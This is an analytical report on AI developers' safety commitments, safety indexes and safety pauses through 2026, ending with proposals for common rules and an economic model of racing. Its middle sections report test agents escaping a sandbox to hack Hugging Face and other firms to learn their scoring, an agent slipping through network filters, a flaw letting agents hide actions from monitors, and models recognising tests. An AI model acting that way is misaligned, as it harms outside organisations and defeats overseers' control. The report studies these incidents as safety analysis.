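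Developers usually describe their safety tests in a document called a system card or model card. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model, and it published a card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a separate card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card about six weeks later. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the results were not available to users at release.

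Brittney Gallagher describes a similar dispute from February 2026 in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. Google had updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems, and it scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's rules require new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance.

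When the group asked about them, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had also run additional evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start.

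A company may have run safety tests without publishing a report, and Google said in both cases that it had done the tests. But outsiders can't check tests they haven't seen. Even a thorough report does less to encourage a race to the top if it's published six weeks late, after many customers have chosen a model.

A developer can publish its safety report on time and still be accused of breaking its own safety rules. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's rules, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods. It also says it has no robust way to evaluate that ability. If so, it can't reliably tell which models need the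 safeguards under its interpretation.

xAI had a clearer rule, which barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. According to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher thinks the risk of losing control may be greater for such models, because they act on their own.

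A campaign group looks for broken promises, so we can't infer from these cases how often companies keep them. But the cases share a difficulty, since each company interpreted its own rule while it had a model ready to sell.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

The rules in these disputes come from safety frameworks, in which developers describe how they will measure and limit the risks of their models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but outside checks on whether companies follow them are still limited. Two revisions show how the rules have come to take competition into account.

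In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. It added that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It said it would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

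This reasoning works best for misuse. If a criminal can get help with a cyberattack from an unprotected model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing the same request. The reasoning works badly for a system with unintended aims, because each new system could escape its developer's control whether or not a rival's system already has. If every other developer promised only to stay a little safer than the least careful one, safety standards would fall across the industry whenever that developer lowered its own.

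Anthropic had made a stronger promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to put matching safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a specified level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* quotes the new condition, under which Anthropic will delay development "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

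Gallagher recounts how two people at Anthropic explained the change. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had put enormous pressure on Anthropic to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he doesn't believe the company gave in.

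Karnofsky's argument is partly about honesty. If finding a danger forces a company to stop, its staff have a reason not to find one. But stopping harms a company so much largely because its rivals carry on, so his argument, like Kaplan's, depends on competition.

The new condition closely resembles Armstrong's model, in which the size of the leader's lead limits how much it can invest in safety. Since at most one developer can be well ahead, the condition would restrain only the leader even if every developer adopted it, and in a close race it would restrain nobody. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted something like this in 2024, arguing that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They expected the pressure to do so to come partly from investors and suppliers of computing power, who would not pay billions for training runs and then accept safety rules that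 cut their returns.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, grades companies on many of these practices. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used only evidence from before 4 June, drawn from public documents and the survey answers. Each expert graded every area, choosing how to weight its indicators. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F.

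The table compares the overall scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's December *AI Safety Index* (2025). It also shows the latest grade for "existential safety", which covers safety research, support for outside researchers, and plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
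| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

Small changes in score mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use between the two editions. xAI and DeepSeek each lost about half their points, which is harder to dismiss.

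The experts also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, says companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. His claim goes further than the commitments described above. OpenAI, for example, still promises not to adjust its safeguards if this would meaningfully raise the overall risk.

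Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several panel members, including Russell, are well known for their concern about advanced AI. A less worried panel might have given higher grades, but it might still have ranked the companies in much the same order, because Anthropic and Mistral are more than two full grades apart.

Mistral, the French developer in last place, told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. It argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that outsiders can examine its models. Relying on customers to add controls is reasonable when the customer is a bank that wants a safe assistant, but a fraudster would leave them out.

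The index also rewards disclosure, so a company could improve its grade by publishing work it has already done. The four companies with the lowest scores, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the survey. Careless companies may be less willing to answer, but a company can also score badly because the experts know little about what it does. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use. They also don't measure spending.

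### Is competition the reason?

Many experts think competition is a serious danger. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in three rounds starting in late 2025. After each round, the experts could read one another's reasons and change their answers. Those who rated competition gave it, on average, a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are, and about a 7% chance if they adopt practical, affordable countermeasures.

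These percentages are opinions, and they use a broad definition of "catastrophe" that includes more than a million deaths but also financial losses of more than $100 billion, which a large cyberattack might cause without killing anyone. The drop to 7% suggests that the experts thought people could do something about competition. But Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with high estimates also had more room to fall.

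Experts in the study mentioned race pressures and first-mover advantage among the causes of the most severe risks. Saeri and colleagues describe the result as a collective-action problem, as in a race to the bottom. OpenAI and Anthropic give similar reasons in their own policies. Companies have a motive to blame their rivals, because competition is a more respectable excuse than profit. But both companies wrote their dependence on rivals into rules they knew critics would read, so it is harder to dismiss as an afterthought.

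Competition can also reward a company for restraint. When Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours. Yet Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days. The refusal was public and easy to understand, unlike most safety testing.

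Some developers might invest little in safety even without rivals, so low investment doesn't by itself show that competition is harmful. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks from frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. A company that doubts the danger has little reason to spend money on preventing it, even without rivals. The institute also says that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek leave the question of extreme risks entirely to their government. They might invest more if the government required it, whatever their rivals did. The experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but that alone doesn't show whether the company doubts the risk or feels it has no time to address it.

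A shortage of experienced researchers may explain low investment in safety better than a shortage of useful work. The Superalignment team reportedly asked for chips and didn't get them, which suggests it had work to use them for, and researchers at Anthropic say they have more promising directions than people to pursue them. According to Fortune, demand for leading AI researchers far exceeds supply, and Google DeepMind reportedly bars some of its researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months after they leave. A company therefore can't quickly triple its experienced safety staff, even if it has the money.

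Others doubt that today's safety research deserves much more money. The index's experts questioned how far interpretability and reading the chain of thought can help, because "detection is not prevention". One commenter on Finke's post went further, arguing that none of the companies does any work that could stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. If that is true, doubling their safety budgets would change little. But longer tests and earlier reports would still be worth paying for, because they can catch ordinary failures and show outsiders how much they don't know.

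The reason developers invest little in safety affects what they would do if competition eased. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing down if other leading developers do the same, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. If they were sincere, they would probably spend some of the extra time on safety. A developer that doubts the danger would have no reason to spend it that way, and might use it to catch up.

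## What did developers do when safety and speed conflicted in 2026?

2026 was the first year in which leading AI developers repeatedly delayed their work for safety. They paused training, held back new models and, in one case, postponed the start of training for the next model. Several of these decisions followed break-ins by AI agents, the most serious being the July attack on Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

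OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment meant to keep them off other people's computers. The agents got out and hacked Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced, on 21 July, that its agents were responsible.

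OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but it had not applied its monitoring to every internal test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped all research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then checked them one at a time before letting them resume. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which its strongest models use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which investigate more thoroughly. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to stop the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

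Other developers soon reported break-ins by their own models. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. In August Meta reported that one of its Muse models had hacked a company during a test. In September, after the Wall Street Journal asked, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

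### Pauses, delays and a shelved model

The table lists the main occasions in 2026 when a developer stopped or postponed something for safety.

| Date | Developer | Reason | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Safety, by Amodei's account | Release of Mythos | About four months | Work on other Claude models |
| August | OpenAI | Hugging Face attack; early signs of Astra's cyber abilities | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Some research under new controls |
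| August | OpenAI | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
| August | Anthropic | Followed Claude's three break-ins | Outside cyber evaluations; riskier training environments | Several weeks | Other training |
| By mid-September | Meta | Safety and security concerns | Release of a Muse model | Unclear | Unclear |
| 20 September | OpenAI | An agent reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Products for customers |
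| 28 September | OpenAI | Unauthorised behaviour | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| November | Anthropic | A higher safety standard | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Smaller research projects |
| November | Anthropic | Models fell short of its standard | General release of some advanced models | Until they meet it | Sales of existing models |

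OpenAI slowed down in August partly because of the attack and partly because it had early evidence that Astra, which had no part in the attack, might reach a level of cyber capability that OpenAI's rules call Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

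On 20 September another agent reached the internet during training. Its task was to identify a person mentioned on a blog, and it used a gap in OpenAI's network filters to consult an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the new monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began a review three minutes later. But an automatic stop failed, which caused confusion, and the run went on for about two and a half hours, far beyond the 30 minutes OpenAI allows for a serious alert.

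OpenAI used the 11-day pause that followed to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Researchers had given the agents code and hints, so agents working alone might not have found every flaw. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

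Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another safety evaluator, reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says one weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

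OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October but shelved it after its own researchers raised concerns. The company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had seemed much safer. OpenAI had tested models on the hardest tasks from the test that led to the July attack, with tempting targets placed within their reach. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But GPT-6 Astra recognises many tests as tests, so this result may overstate how safe it is. The concerns about GPT-6.1 also suggest that good behaviour in one model may not carry over to the next.

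Anthropic's August measures covered cyber evaluations by outsiders and some of its training environments, the simulated settings where a model acts and is scored. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned the delay to Muse but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

Anthropic's November delay was different because no incident prompted it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei wanted the company to meet a higher standard and would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. The company is using the time to protect its weights from theft and improve its models' alignment. It has also made it harder for new models to speed up work on their successors. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new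 frontier model in research on making later models more capable.

Anthropic also moved staff. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had already left teams such as pre-training to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following them. The second group alone is more than a quarter as large as the 373 safety staff Olson counted at four companies. But Anthropic has over 5,000 employees, and many of those who moved may be working on computer security, which Olson may not have counted.

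### What stayed on schedule

GPT-6 Astra began rolling out on 3 September, six days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run. By then the company had confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI initially let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and a monitoring system could stop the model in the middle of a task.

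OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests. In tests that used tricks to get past its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a criminal tried ten times and each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10), so OpenAI couldn't rely on refusals alone. Other filters should stop some of these attempts, and OpenAI can close a suspicious account.

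Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down. It announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. These releases are consistent with a real delay in November, because postponing pre-training affects products only months later, but they show that customers had not yet lost anything they could notice.

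Holding back a release also does little about some of the dangers that led to the pauses. It prevents the public from misusing a model, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, and the one that reached the internet in September was in training. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. If OpenAI's researchers keep using GPT-6.1 Astra, shelving it doesn't protect the public from the model's own unauthorised behaviour.

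### Objections from inside the companies

In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had worked on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. In a post that drew more than 125 million views, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him as saying that executives who speak sensibly to the press express fear in private.

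Coxon had limited evidence about Anthropic. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon had worked there for only four months and had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors. He worried about what would happen as the pressure grew, because people who have to race "have to cut corners". He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he gained nothing from raising the company's value.

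Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, called Coxon's warning correct and said Anthropic had no plan yet. If the person responsible for this work believes that, a delay of a few weeks is unlikely to be enough to make a superintelligence safe.

Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier, argued in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier developer to underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. He gave no figures for how much developers spent on safety or how much would be enough, so his argument rested on his experience and his judgement of the danger.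 He was about to join METR because he thought companies would not slow down while outsiders couldn't see what they were doing.

Benton thinks that holding AI progress to its present pace could be a win, and doesn't ask for a complete stop. In November Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, some employees thought the companies could still fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had added safety requirements that could slow future releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even at a commercial cost.

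More than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters the day its shares began trading, demanding a ban on letting AI build more powerful AI on its own. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a wider break between the company and safety researchers who had been among its closest allies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic responded that it remains true to its vision and wants companies to compete on safety.

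People who resign or protest are not a random sample of a company's staff, and contented employees have less reason to talk to reporters. But Hubinger still works at Anthropic and agrees with Coxon about the danger. The objectors disagree with their employers mainly over whether a cautious developer should be building such systems at all.

### What the delays cost

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the runs it monitors. If generating the model's attempts at tasks during a training run would otherwise cost $100 million, monitoring would add about $20 million. The 20% increase is twice the 10% performance tax that Jan Leike thought might be prohibitive, but the comparison is inexact because customers feel a performance tax directly, whereas the developer bears most of the cost of monitoring.

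OpenAI's two training pauses lasted a total of 25 days, or about 7% of a year. They didn't cover all its training, so OpenAI probably lost less than 7% of a year's progress. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have been a bigger loss, since OpenAI had already done most of the work and couldn't earn anything from the model while it was shelved.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead if it stopped for six weeks and its rivals didn't. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks. Anthropic won't fall behind by the full six weeks, because its smaller research projects continue. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei expects them to make up for only some of the delay.

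The longest delay received little attention at the time. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the clearest claim that a developer let rivals catch up for safety. The estimate is Amodei's own, and nobody can observe how large the lead would have been if Anthropic had released Mythos in February.

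### Reasons for suspicion

Four of the nine entries in the table followed a break-in or an escape. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, so by August it had to do something about its test environments, whatever it thought about superintelligence. A pause like this shows that a company responds to accidents, but not that it would stop because of a danger that hasn't yet caused one. OpenAI's worry about Astra's cyber abilities, its decision on GPT-6.1 and Anthropic's November delay are better evidence that companies would.

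The pauses were also short compared with how fast the companies are improving their models. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic stopped for six weeks every year and worked at the doubled pace for the other 46, it would still advance about 1.8 times as fast as before (2 × 46/52). So the pauses give safety researchers some extra time, but much less than they lost to the acceleration.

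OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in August, so neither necessarily lost ground to the other. That makes the pauses look like less of a sacrifice, but it doesn't make them insincere, since supporters of pacing want rivals to slow down together. The pauses are weaker evidence of what a developer would do if its rival kept going.

The strongest suspicions concern Anthropic's stock market listing. It raised about $81 billion, the most of any listing on record, and the shares began trading on 19 November. On 24 November they fell below the listing price for the first time. Six days later, Amodei announced the training delay, and the shares rose 15.9% in a day. The rise added roughly $150 billion to Anthropic's value, which had been close to $1 trillion.

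Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that Anthropic turned a minor schedule change into publicity. Outsiders never saw the original November date, can't check when pre-training begins, and have no say in whether the safety work is finished. Anthropic had also already said, in a document for investors filed on 26 October, that it was postponing pre-training by more than a month.

That document also weakens part of the suspicion, because it shows that Anthropic made the decision at least a month before its share price fell. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something. Anthropic could still have chosen when to publicise the delay. The rise in the share price is poor evidence of its motives, because a major stock index was adding Anthropic that day and funds that track the index had to buy the shares. Even without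 those purchases, investors might buy shares after a delay because they expect it to prevent an expensive accident.

Critics also accuse Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would keep out competitors, as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, did in 2025. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually gain control of their regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the debate about AI is open and much of the public distrusts the industry. A rule can help the company that proposes it and still make AI safer, so the company's motive doesn't determine whether the rule is good.

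Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, notes that interpretations of Amodei's September call for pacing range from a marketing ploy to a proposal far too weak for the danger. He considers Amodei mostly honest but thinks his plan has serious flaws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with sometimes making substantial sacrifices to do the right thing and calls other decisions deeply disappointing. He has also warned that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic's choices in ways outsiders can't see. For example, a company might postpone a training run because its chips or data aren't ready and describe the delay as caution.

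Both readings are partly right. The developers gave up time, computing power and probably revenue through the delays, which is hard to explain if safety was only a slogan. But most of the known sacrifices lasted a few weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic remained the two leading developers throughout. Their conduct is good evidence that they will make moderate sacrifices for safety, but weak evidence that either would give up the lead to a less careful rival. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

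### What evidence would settle the dispute?

The first useful evidence could come in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether its next model is ready for pre-training. If it had published the standard it wants to meet, outsiders could compare the decision with the results. Extending the six-week period would be especially convincing if a rival had just released a stronger model, because Anthropic would then have a clear commercial reason to start. Starting on time wouldn't show bad faith, since six weeks may have been enough. But starting without meeting its published standard would strongly support the sceptics.

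Independent evaluators with access to internal records could check whether the November date was real and whether the chips and data were ready by then. They could also check how Anthropic used the computing power it saved, and whether safety's share of research computing power rose. If most of the savings went to other capability research, the delay slowed one model without slowing the company's overall progress. If the change in priorities is lasting, many of the staff who moved to safety work should still be there after pre-training begins.

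Delays that companies never announced would be even more informative, because they can't have been made for publicity. Internal records might show that a developer postponed a profitable model over a danger nobody outside the company had heard about, or that its staff asked for such a delay and executives refused.

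## Can common rules ease the pressure to race?

Suppose one frontier developer is three months ahead of its closest rival and stops for three months to work on safety. The lead disappears if the rival carries on, but remains if both stop. A rule that slows everyone down therefore means each developer loses much less ground by doing the same safety work. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, complain that OpenAI paused training in September at a real cost without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

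A common rule works only if it binds every developer that could overtake those who obey it. Outsiders must also be able to check who is obeying, because a developer that secretly breaks the rule gains the most when everyone else has slowed down. And the rule has to keep working as new rivals appear, including any that build on another developer's openly released model.

### What was in force by December 2026

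None of the measures in force limited how fast developers could improve their models. The two that would do so were only proposals.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who can enforce it | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Begun at Anthropic | Nobody outside the company | No, but they could check a limit |
| White House Accord | Signed by six companies | Nobody | No |
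| California, New York and Illinois laws | Passed; New York's takes effect in January 2027 | The states | No |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | The European Commission | No, but it can force a model off the market |
| Amodei's five principles | Proposed | US government | Yes |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Proposed | Not specified | Yes |

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access to a developer's models and processes. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* says his plan would let evaluators enter the offices, use the systems and read internal risk assessments. They could also publish their findings, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. An evaluator could tell whether a company that claims to have stopped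 a training run has done so.

Anthropic agreed to an independent assessment by METR in October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A month later, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would have without it. The finding was awkward for a company calling for a slower pace, so METR's publishing it is a good sign of its independence. But unlike a bank, which can't send its supervisors away, Anthropic could end the arrangement because it is voluntary.

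The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The Accord has no penalties, and the companies don't have to publish what the auditors find.

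The state laws are binding but require less. Amodei explains that Anthropic supported them because detailed rules written too early might have missed the most serious risks. Developers would disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents, giving legislators evidence they could use to write better laws later. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company worth hundreds of billions.

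The European Union's AI Act has stronger enforcement. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test and secure them, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. But the Act is mainly about models on the European market, so it does less to limit what an American company does with a model before release.

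### A speed limit on self-improvement

In June 2026 Amodei called for a US agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he compared this to aviation, where an aircraft must pass inspection before it enters service. His five principles, published on 30 November, go further and also cover what happens inside a company.

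The first principle requires a risk assessment before a developer trains a new frontier model or uses it internally. The second requires tests by government agencies or organisations they license, and would let the government block training and internal use as well as release, according to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The third requires embedded evaluators.

The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days.

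How much a wait slows progress depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose it makes research k times as fast as the old model does. During a wait of W days, researchers using the old model get only W/k days' worth of work done, so they lose

W × (1 − 1/k) days

If the new model doubles the speed of research, waiting 14 days to use it delays research by 7 days, and waiting 90 days delays it by 45. If the model makes research five times as fast, the 90-day wait causes a 72-day delay. The rule therefore slows developers most when self-improvement is strongest, which is when they most need slowing down. It also gives evaluators time to examine a model before developers use it to help build the next one.

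The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Anthropic's own version absurdly weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would gain Anthropic only 84 days, even if researchers got nothing done during them. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and a first small step, and says Anthropic may lengthen it. He wants a law because Anthropic would lose ground if it adopted the longer wait alone.

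The fifth principle is pacing. In September Amodei favoured checkpoints, where a developer whose model had reached a certain capability level would need evidence of specific safety properties before continuing.

### Limits tied to what people can monitor

Altman and Brockman published a similar idea hours after Amodei's essay. They want developers to agree on how far AI may surpass people, and to raise the limit as safeguards and human abilities improve. They argue that even a system that tries to do what people intend could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. They would make the first threshold depend on whether people can reliably monitor what a model does. A developer that understood its models better could then advance sooner, so competition would give it a reason to invest in understanding them.

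OpenAI proposes measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If p is always 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so developers might agree not to go below a certain perplexity until their monitoring improves.

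Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing the perplexity threshold. OpenAI has promised to publish its figures, but they come from internal code that outsiders can't check. Embedded evaluators could help by testing every company's models on the same secret text.

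Diario TI also notes that the proposal doesn't specify who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. Without those details, OpenAI's plan depends on rivals already trusting each other, though it is supposed to create that trust.

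### How much of the haste comes from rivalry?

A common rule helps most if developers hurry mainly because they are competing with each other. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to separate rivalry from other reasons for hurrying. He models three companies during a "takeoff", which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research.

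When the companies race, each spends 50%. The takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that suits the three companies best, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%.

A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger enough to make up for arriving later. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle:

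racing hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies, and r is the rate at which they discount future profits. κ is how strongly a month's lead improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, no company can gain by arriving before the others, and the companies count all the harm they might do to one another, so the hurdle is just r, or 0.25% a month. A racing company therefore turns down delays that would remove up to 33 times as much danger as the companies would jointly require.

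Gan gives two estimates of how much of the extra risk comes from rivalry, 91% and 39%, which average 65%. The rest comes from each company ignoring the harm to the others. If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, so rivalry is no longer the larger cause.

Gan did not estimate the main inputs from data. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI. He also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, then chose κ to produce that result. The model is therefore not independent evidence of how strong rivalry is. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals and the money companies earn from customers along the way, and assumes the danger ends when the takeoff does.

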